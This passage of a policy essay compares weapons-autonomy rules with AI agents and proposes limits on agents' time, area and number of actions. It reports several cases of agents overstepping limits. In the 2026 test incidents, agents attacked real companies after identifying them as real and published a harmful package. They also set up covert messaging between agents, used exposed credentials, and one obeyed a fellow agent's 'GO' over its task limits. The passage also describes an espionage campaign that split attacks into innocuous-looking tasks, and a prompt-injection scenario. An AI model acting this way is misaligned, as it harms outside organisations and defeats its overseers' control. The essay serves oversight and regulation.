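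Human operators chose the victims by entering a target at the start of each campaign. They also approved the move from scouting a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen credentials to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. These decisions took little time. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

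The share of the work a machine does is therefore a poor guide to who selected the target. For example, a missile can steer itself to a ship that a person chose.

Claude had more choice of targets inside the networks. It tried stolen credentials on systems it had discovered, which Anthropic describes as "self-directed targeting". The operators had named a company, and Claude found the valuable databases. The selection level therefore depends on what counts as the object. The agent is at level 1 if the object is the organisation, or at level 2 if the operators gave it a list of organisations. If each computer counts as an object, the agent is at level 3 or 4. Rating by organisation is better for identifying who chose the victim, since the operators set out to harm the organisation.

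On the user-role scale, the operators were approvers, which is level 4. That rating better reflects the risk, because the operators had little to do, and a few people with such an agent can attack many organisations at once. The selection test better identifies who was responsible, because it leads directly to the people who entered the names, but it gives a very serious misuse of an agent one of the lowest levels.

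Neither scale measures intent. A security firm that tested 30 clients with their consent, using the same software and the same approvals, would get the same ratings. The operators told Claude that they worked for such firms. They also had Claude divide the attacks into small technical tasks that, according to Anthropic, each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", so a check on single acts would have missed much of the campaign.

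### Test agents that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had entered systems outside the tests. OpenAI's agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps it run tests.

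In these tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The testers wanted the agents to attack something, but they had not chosen the systems described below.

| Incident | What the testers had in mind | How the agent reached a real system |
|---|---|---|
| Shared name | A fictional company with the same name as a real website | The model had trouble reaching the fictional company and attacked the real one |
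| Planted package | A fictional company's computers | The model published harmful software for that company to install, and others installed it |
| Wide scan | A fictional target | The model could not reach the target, scanned about 9,000 others and entered one |
| Hugging Face | A piece of software to break into | The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers |

The testers had named a company, but the name fitted two companies, so it was ambiguous, like a user's request to delete "the old one". In all four runs of this test, the model eventually identified the system as real and still continued the attack.

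The planted package is the closest to a mine. The model laid it as a trap for a fictional company, but fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it during the hour or so it was online. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs such packages to check them. The model had no information that this company existed. The company set off the trap through an ordinary act, as a person does by opening a door wired to a bomb. The model then used the company's credentials to go further into its systems, so the attack went from victim activation to target selection in a single run.

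This run also shows why an agent is a poor judge of which acts are consequential. According to Anthropic, the model at first reasoned correctly that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

In the wide scan, the model searched for a target much as a Harpy does, but nobody had approved a target profile. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real. In the Hugging Face case, the models also worked out where the answers were likely to be, which goes beyond matching and searching.

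Staff at the two companies started the tests, so a person triggered the agents in every case. Selection is harder to rate. Anthropic's instructions set no limit on where to look for the flag, which puts the agents at level 4. But the testers thought the environment was sealed, so they could have listed every computer in it and rated the agents at level 2. An inspector who accepted their description would have certified the wrong level. OpenAI's agents were told to break into a particular piece of software, which is level 1, but they attacked Hugging Face. The selection level records which choices people left to an agent, so it does not predict what the agent will do if it ignores its limits.

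The testers were observers, level 5 on the user-role scale. They could read records of the runs but took no part in them, and often nobody was watching. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The selection test identifies Anthropic's mistake better than the user-role scale does. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had made clear which systems were in scope. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem. It intended GPT-5.6 Sol to attack only a simulated network, but OpenAI reports that the institute did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the open internet. The user-role scale is more helpful in the Hugging Face case,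 because the task already had a narrow object and the missing safeguard was supervision. In both cases the company that ran the tests is responsible for the arrangement, though Irregular shares responsibility for the misconfiguration. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

### Choosing an object and choosing a purpose

The agents chose which systems to attack, but they may not have chosen the purpose of the attacks. Anthropic saw no evidence that a model had pursued a goal of its own. The testers wanted the models to find the flag, and the models looked for it in the wrong systems. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) likewise described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

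The trigger-and-selection scale has no level for an agent that replaces its user's stated aim with another. Weapons provide no precedent for this, because a weapon such as the Harpy cannot switch from hunting radars to a different task.

In a later account, OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access that might help the other agents. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". It is unclear whether these agents had adopted a new purpose or were only serving the old one indirectly.

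One way to tell the difference is to ask whether an agent would stop once it had finished its original task. Some agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the correct flag because they believed, wrongly, that the test also checked how they had obtained it. The extra work gained them nothing, but they were still working for the score rather than for a new purpose. The agents that helped others are harder to classify. OpenAI quotes one that noted that helping would not benefit its own task, but also that the group might find a generally useful method.

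The difference affects who is responsible. If an agent chooses an object to serve its user's purpose, we can ask whether the user left too much open. If it has taken up another purpose, the user's instruction explains little and the agent's training matters more. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced them. A change of purpose is better treated as a failure that the developer must report and correct than as a fifth level that an owner could ask to have certified.

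### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission has had to consider whether the AI Act covers agents that are still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Its AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had sent the companies formal requests for information. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the first requests to developers included, among other things, a question about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

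The obstacle is Article 2(8), under which the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reads this as covering the time before any deployment, including internal deployment. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing. He called it a stretch to say that an agent has gone into service because it escaped, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

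An unnamed Commission official read the Act differently, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce it during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Whether the Act applied would then depend on the outcome, so if two companies ran the same careless test, it would apply only to the one whose agent escaped. Norway made a similar objection in Geneva to classifying weapons by whether they had killed anyone.

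The Commission also takes a broader position that avoids this problem. It told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. This position is hard to reconcile with the plain words of the exemption, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

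The exemption may also protect some of the models less than others. OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. If it was on the EU market by July, OpenAI would have a weaker case for exempting that model's actions. GPT-5.6 Sol agents played a smaller part in the break-in, but they copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

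On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission, which can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Neither autonomy scale would settle the dispute, because the exemption depends on whether a model has reached the market or gone into service, not on who chose its objects or supervised it.

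### Text planted by an outsider

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey them. Suppose a stranger emails the shop that uses the mail responder, asks about an order, and then tells the agent to send the last hundred customers' addresses to another mailbox. If the agent obeys, the stranger has triggered the leak, rather than the agent's owner or the customers who are harmed.

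The mail responder is rated "level 3, event" on the trigger-and-selection scale. The "event" part is useful because, under the duties for event triggers, a message must never count as permission. The level is less informative because the scale assumes that the agent makes every choice its owner leaves open. Here, the shop described a class of messages to answer, but the stranger chose the addresses.

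The user-role scale rates the shop as an observer, at level 5, which correctly suggests that nobody would stop the reply before it went out. But the rating would be the same if only the shop's own staff could write to the agent, even though the attack would then be much harder, so the trigger test identifies this risk better.

The user-role scale suits the research agent better than the trigger test does. An analyst starts each run, so under the trigger test the trigger is a person and the owner has no extra duty. But during the run, the agent may open a web page that contains planted instructions. The trigger test is enough for a mine because a mine takes in nothing new after the footstep, whereas an agent reads new material at every step, and any of it can prompt the next act. The user-role scale classes the analyst as a consultant, at level 3, who may notice that the findings have gone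 wrong.

As with the selection test, the trigger test needs a repair, which is to apply it to each consequential act as well as to the start of the run. If the research agent could both read outside material and take consequential actions such as sending emails, its owner would then have the duties that go with an event trigger.

Something close to a prompt injection happened during the Hugging Face incident. One agent recognised that its task did not cover an attack on outside systems and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. As in a prompt injection, the agent accepted an unauthorised instruction, although this one came from a fellow agent and was not hidden in other material. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

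The shop is like a soldier who lays a mine for enemy troops without thinking of the shepherd who will step on it. Both have set up something that responds to whoever comes along. Unlike the shepherd, who is innocent and gets hurt, the author of the planted text acts on purpose and harms other people. Planted text can also turn an agent that answers questions into one that leaks addresses, whereas a footstep can't change what a mine does.

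The comparison is most useful for deciding what the owner is responsible for. The 1996 protocol regulates the decision to place a mine, and a regulator could similarly hold the shop responsible for letting an agent with access to customer records read an inbox that anyone can write to. The attacker is still mainly to blame, and the developer may be at fault if the model follows planted instructions too readily.

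### Agents that direct other agents

In the espionage campaign, Claude also acted as a coordinator that divided attacks into tasks for other instances of Claude, called sub-agents. One sub-agent might scan a network while another checked stolen credentials. Level 1 requires a human to name the object, so a sub-agent does not meet it when the coordinator names the computer to check. The sub-agent's trigger is unclear, since no person chose when it started.

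The user-role scale has a similar problem. It defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, and for a sub-agent that may be the coordinator. A sub-agent that waits for detailed orders then looks like level 1, even though its "operator" is a machine. On either scale, a developer could split one highly autonomous agent into 20 parts and claim a low level for each.

A regulator could solve this by rating a group of agents as one system, as paragraph 25 from the Geneva talks does with the scattered components of a weapon. Only decisions made by people would then lower the group's level. The espionage group would be at level 1 or 2 for selection, because operators named the organisations, and at level 4 for the user's role. The selection test is again better for identifying the people responsible, because it does not stop at the agent that gave the last order.

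This remedy works less well for OpenAI's agents, because nobody had grouped them. The company gave them separate tasks and did not intend them to communicate. The agents found a way to leave one another messages and then divided the work, with some looking for weaknesses and others for credentials. One agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and another later used them to break in. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

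No single agent selected Hugging Face the way a Harpy selects a radar. Sari's description of selection as a series of filters fits better, although the agents did nearly all of the filtering here, while people do the early filtering in his examples.

Each agent was at level 1 for selection, because its task named a piece of software. The group had no level, because no person had given it an instruction. On the user-role scale, both the individual agents and the group were at level 5. Neither scale could have revealed the danger beforehand, since both apply to an arrangement that someone has set up. Afterwards, the user-role scale is more useful because it directs attention to who was watching. According to OpenAI, an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant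 this was, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new way to leave messages, and three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

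## Limits on time, area and number

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried on for days after they had found the answer to their test. An enforced time limit could have stopped them even if nobody was watching, and without anyone having to decide how autonomous they were. Weapons law relies heavily on such limits. It is less clear whether a limit helps determine a system's level of autonomy or is a condition that a rule can place on a system at any level.

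### Limits inside and outside the definition

The convention on cluster munitions includes limits in its definition. A munition that passes the other tests is exempt if it has nine submunitions but banned if it has ten. The 1996 mine protocol separates its limits from its definition. In the text that UNMAS publishes, Article 2 defines a mine by what makes it explode, without mentioning how long it lasts. Articles 5 and 6 and the Technical Annex contain the rules on lifetime. An anti-personnel mine that never destroys itself is still an anti-personnel mine, but an army that lays it outside a guarded area breaks the protocol.

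Whether a time limit defines a level or is a condition on agents affects what a developer can avoid by staying just under it. If a rule put agents in its strictest level only when their sessions lasted more than an hour, a developer could restart an agent every 59 minutes and avoid every duty at that level. Similarly, the owners of SMArt and BONUS do not have to report on these weapons because they fall just outside the cluster ban. If the hour were a condition instead, restarting the agent would still evade the time limit, but the agent's other duties would remain.

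Even in the cluster munitions convention, the limits do not measure autonomy. The banned CBU-105 and the permitted BONUS both let their submunitions choose which vehicles to hit. The CBU-105 fails the limits on the number and weight of submunitions, which affect how much damage one bomb can do but not whether a person or a submunition chooses each target.

Time limits work the same way for agents. Suppose a company gives two copies of the clean-up agent the same instruction, but ends one copy's access after an hour and the other's after a month. Half an hour in, both are choosing files in the same way, and people have made the same share of the choices for each.

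The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, similarly separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal. An agent that can read any file without asking but cannot change one has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can browse the web and change files, but only with approval at each step, has a large action-space and little autonomy. Lists of permitted systems and caps on spending reduce the action-space.

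One exception, new to this comparison, is that a limit lowers an agent's selection level if it narrows the candidates so far that someone could list them all before the run. If the clean-up agent can work only in one folder, and nobody can add files to it, its class of old build files becomes a closed list and the agent drops from level 3 to level 2. A short run can have nearly the same effect, because few new files will appear in five minutes. A cap on the number of files doesn't lower the level, because an agent that may delete only one file still chooses which one.

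### The limits in an agent's terms

No treaty or standard sets out the pairings in this table, but existing products and guidance contain most of the controls.

| Limit on weapons | Counterpart for an agent | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Active life, as for self-destructing mines | Access that ends at a set time | Credentials that expire |
| Area, as for a fenced minefield | The systems the agent can reach | A list of permitted systems, with the rest blocked |
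| Number, as for submunitions | Actions or money per task | A cap that the tool or payment system checks |
| Loss of control, as in the 1907 one-hour rule | Shutdown when supervision lapses | Tools that stop working without a regular signal |

All four controls have to work outside the model. Telling an agent not to use the internet does not remove its access, and Anthropic's test models had internet access even though they had been told they did not. IMDA recommends blocking a tool rather than telling the agent not to use it, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions in its prompt.

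IMDA advises that authorisations should normally be "time- or session-bound" and that an agent should not be able to pass them on. CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding agent that IMDA's framework describes, follows this advice only in part. A user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, which makes it closer to a mine with no self-destruct mechanism.

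Scattered anti-personnel mines need two mechanisms, self-destruction and self-deactivation, and an agent could have counterparts of both. Software that closes the session corresponds to self-destruction. A credential that expires corresponds to self-deactivation, as when a mine's battery runs out. The protocol requires that exhaustion to be "irreversible", so an expiring credential does not meet the requirement if the agent can renew it, or can pick up another that someone has left exposed, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

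A fence around a minefield limits area by keeping civilians out, since the mines do not move, whereas a list of permitted systems limits it by keeping the agent in. An agent may need both kinds of barrier. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD confines agents from outside suppliers to the suppliers' own products by default. Closer to the minefield fence, employees at Stability Solutions, a data company, check outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent, so that a stranger cannot set it off with a planted instruction.

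A cap on number has to limit the total number of actions. IMDA suggests rate limits, which restrict how fast an agent uses its tools, but an agent that may send ten emails a minute can send 432,000 in 30 days. A cap on each session has the same weakness as the cluster convention's limit on each munition, because an owner can start more sessions. A cap on the owner's account would be safer.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, combines three of the limits in one credential for its payroll agent. The human resources director issues the credential before each monthly run. It names the employee records the agent can use, caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and is valid only for that payroll cycle. Secure hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks any that violate them.

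An agent's supervisor could copy the 1907 one-hour rule by sending a signal every few minutes, with the agent's tools set to stop when the signals stop. IMDA comes close by recommending that systems refuse an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. But this default would block only actions that need approval, so an agent that needs no approvals would keep working after its supervisor had gone.

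Loss of control is also harder to identify for an agent than for a drifting mine. The clean-up agent's owner intends it to run at two in the morning without contact with anyone, so a lack of contact does not mean that supervision has lapsed. Supervision lapses when the owner changes jobs and nobody takes over the schedule. For scheduled agents, the signal of continued supervision might have to be a monthly confirmation from a named person.

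### Where the likeness fails

Self-destruction fully disposes of a mine because a mine has no copies. Software can be copied, and some agents start sub-agents with their own access. These copies and sub-agents may keep running after the first session is closed. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management, and notes that current identity systems do not work well when an agent creates several sub-agents. A time limit therefore has to cover everything that a session starts.

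Area has no natural measure on a network. A minefield can be measured in acres, but the number of systems an agent may use is a poor guide to how far it can reach. One permitted system might hold a single spreadsheet, while another is an email account from which the agent can write to anyone. A "computer use" agent, which operates a browser and mouse as a person would, may have just one tool. According to IMDA, that tool lets it take any action a human could take with the same computer and browser. A regulator could limit the kinds of system an agent may reach, or the people it may contact, but could not set a numerical limit equivalent to one on acreage.

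An agent's effects can also outlast its session. In its last minute, an agent might sign a contract, publish faulty code or set up a task that runs every night. Its credentials could then expire on time without undoing any of this. IMDA treats reversibility as a separate factor in assessing risk and gives contracts as an example of changes that are hard to undo.

Mine law deals with leftover mines through a separate duty to clear them. After active hostilities end, the parties must clear, remove, destroy or maintain their mines "without delay". For an agent, the equivalent would be to list what it created or changed and have someone remove what should not remain. This would deal with the nightly task but not the contract.

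A mine is harmless once it stops working, but stopping an agent can do harm. An agent that loses its access halfway through payroll, for example, may have paid only half the staff. A shutdown rule for agents needs to specify what state the work should be in when the agent stops, a requirement the 1907 rule on mines did not need.

### Ten thousand mines, ten thousand sessions

Of 10,000 anti-personnel mines that meet the 1996 standard, up to 1,000 could remain undestroyed after 30 days, and up to 10 could still function after 120 days.

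Suppose a company starts 10,000 agent sessions in a day, each meant to end within an hour. Software closes the sessions, and as a back-up, their credentials expire after four hours, the same ratio as the protocol's 30 and 120 days. At the same failure rates, up to 1,000 sessions could stay open past one hour, and up to 10 could still act after four.

The same numbers have different consequences for agents, because a leftover mine can explode only once, while an open session can keep acting. If each open session could take 100 actions an hour, the 1,000 sessions could take 300,000 actions in the three hours before the back-up worked. The company would also start another 10,000 sessions the next day. If it left 10 sessions open every day and never found them, it would have 3,650 open sessions after a year.

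Many of these sessions would do nothing because they had finished their tasks. The dangerous ones would be those that an event could restart, such as a forgotten mail responder, and those whose credentials an outsider could steal. Security Point Break (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals in which 81% said that manipulated prompts could expose credentials or tokens.

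The figure of 10 also depends on the back-up working when the first mechanism fails. If one identity server both closed the sessions and cancelled the credentials, a single fault could leave all 1,000 able to act, which is 100 times the number the protocol allows.

A company could check its own failure rate far more easily than an army can. It would record when each session should end, then test after that time whether the process was still running and whether its credentials still worked. If it found no failures in about 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 sessions is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

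Nobody appears to publish such a rate. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, which count organisations or staff rather than sessions. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) describes the 82% as organisations with unknown agents running. BriefGlance's *AI Agent 'Retirement Debt' Threatens Enterprise Security, CSA Survey Finds* more carefully describes them as organisations that had discovered such agents in the past year, and adds that only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. In the Security Point Break survey, a third of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials.

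These results suggest that many agents remain in place after they are no longer needed, but do not show whether the share is one in ten or one in 10,000. Token Security, a security company with an interest in the subject, commissioned the Alliance's survey of 418 professionals, according to The Paypers.

The 1996 protocol requires armies to record the number and types of scattered mines they lay, the date and time, and the self-destruction periods. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many there were and when each should have stopped. Many companies lack this information about their agents. Okta, which sells identity software, reported in its survey *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) that 47% of security chiefs were confident they could identify all their agents. Limits on area often fail too. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% of respondents said their agents never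 exceeded their intended permissions.

### What official rules require

The EU's AI Act mentions levels of autonomy without setting any. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The phrase helps define an AI system but gives no way to rank systems by autonomy. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not govern the weapons that these limits come from.

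The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that AI agents are not a separate category under the Act because its general definitions already cover them. Apart from outright bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect this classification because it does not change the system's purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter checks every result, while an agent that tidies files unsupervised probably is not.

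Autonomy matters only after a system is classified as high-risk. *Article 14*, published on the European Commission's help site, requires oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but gives no method for determining the level. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. This deals with the half-finished payroll only if someone presses the button. The article sets no limit on how long a system can run, how many systems it can reach or how many actions it can take.

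These duties do not apply yet. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* says they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons. Those standards would be a natural place to explain how to measure a level of autonomy.

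The Commission can also consider a general-purpose model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, a finding that brings further duties. Here too, autonomy is one of several factors and has no scale. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

Singapore uses both levels and limits, though only as guidance. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the digital ministry (MDDI), says that organisations should limit agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data. IMDA's framework describes four degrees of human involvement. It cites the five user roles of Feng and colleagues but largely merges the collaborator and the consultant. It does not attach a fixed set of duties to any of the four degrees.

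The framework's limits have no figures either. It calls for time-bound authorisations, lists of trusted servers and rate limits, but leaves each organisation to set the hours and numbers. It advises against leaving OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, unsupervised "for extended periods", whereas the 1907 convention set a limit of one hour. The omission is understandable, because a figure that suited both a payroll agent and a coding agent would be hard to find, but it means that an inspector could not use the framework to show that a particular limit was too loose.

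In one of its case studies, the Singapore bank OCBC uses agents to draft reports on where customers' wealth comes from. The agents can start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, a limit the bank calls "no self-initiation of actions".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes the programme as dealing with security, identity and how agents work with other systems. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a NIST centre has also published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents. Neither account mentions autonomy levels or limits on time, area or number. The work could still make such limits easier to enforce, because a system cannot cancel an agent's access unless it can tell that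 agent apart from its owner and from other agents. In the Security Point Break survey, 68% of respondents said they could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from those of people.

### Whether limits are enough

The argument for using limits without levels is that limits restrict what an agent can reach. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot make a payment, whether its owner named every object or stated only a purpose. An inspector can test that restriction directly, whereas an agent's level depends on the scale, and two reasonable autonomy scales put the research agent at opposite ends. Limits can also hold when an agent ignores its instructions. OpenAI's agents had a level 1 task when they attacked Hugging Face, so a certificate showing their level would not have protected anyone. A working barrier would have, but the one OpenAI had built failed.

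Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, set its agents' autonomy by sorting IT requests, without ranking the agents first. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

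A regulator cannot give every agent the same limits, because limits tight enough for an agent that moves money would make one that sorts photographs useless. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. Mine law similarly sets stricter rules on the lifetime of anti-personnel mines than on that of anti-vehicle mines. MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency. It gives agents at low levels a light review, and is building automatic enforcement of its policies before it allows the highest levels.

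The reply shows that some sorting has to come first, but not that it must be by autonomy. The mine protocol sorts mines by victim and method of delivery, and Dayos sorts by the consequences of a mistake. MSD's levels combine human oversight with permissions and access to data, so they don't measure autonomy alone either.

Autonomy still matters when the possible loss is the same, because it affects how likely that loss is. Suppose two agents can each pay up to £10,000 from the same account. One pays an invoice that a manager has named, and the other decides which invoices to pay. The worst single mistake would cost the same in both cases, and the payment would be equally hard to recover. But the second agent has more ways to go wrong, which is why IMDA counts autonomy among the factors that affect how likely harm is, and the scope of an agent's actions among those that affect how bad it would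 be. A regulator who looked only at the possible loss would give both agents the same cap, although the case for a low cap is stronger for the agent that chooses the invoices.
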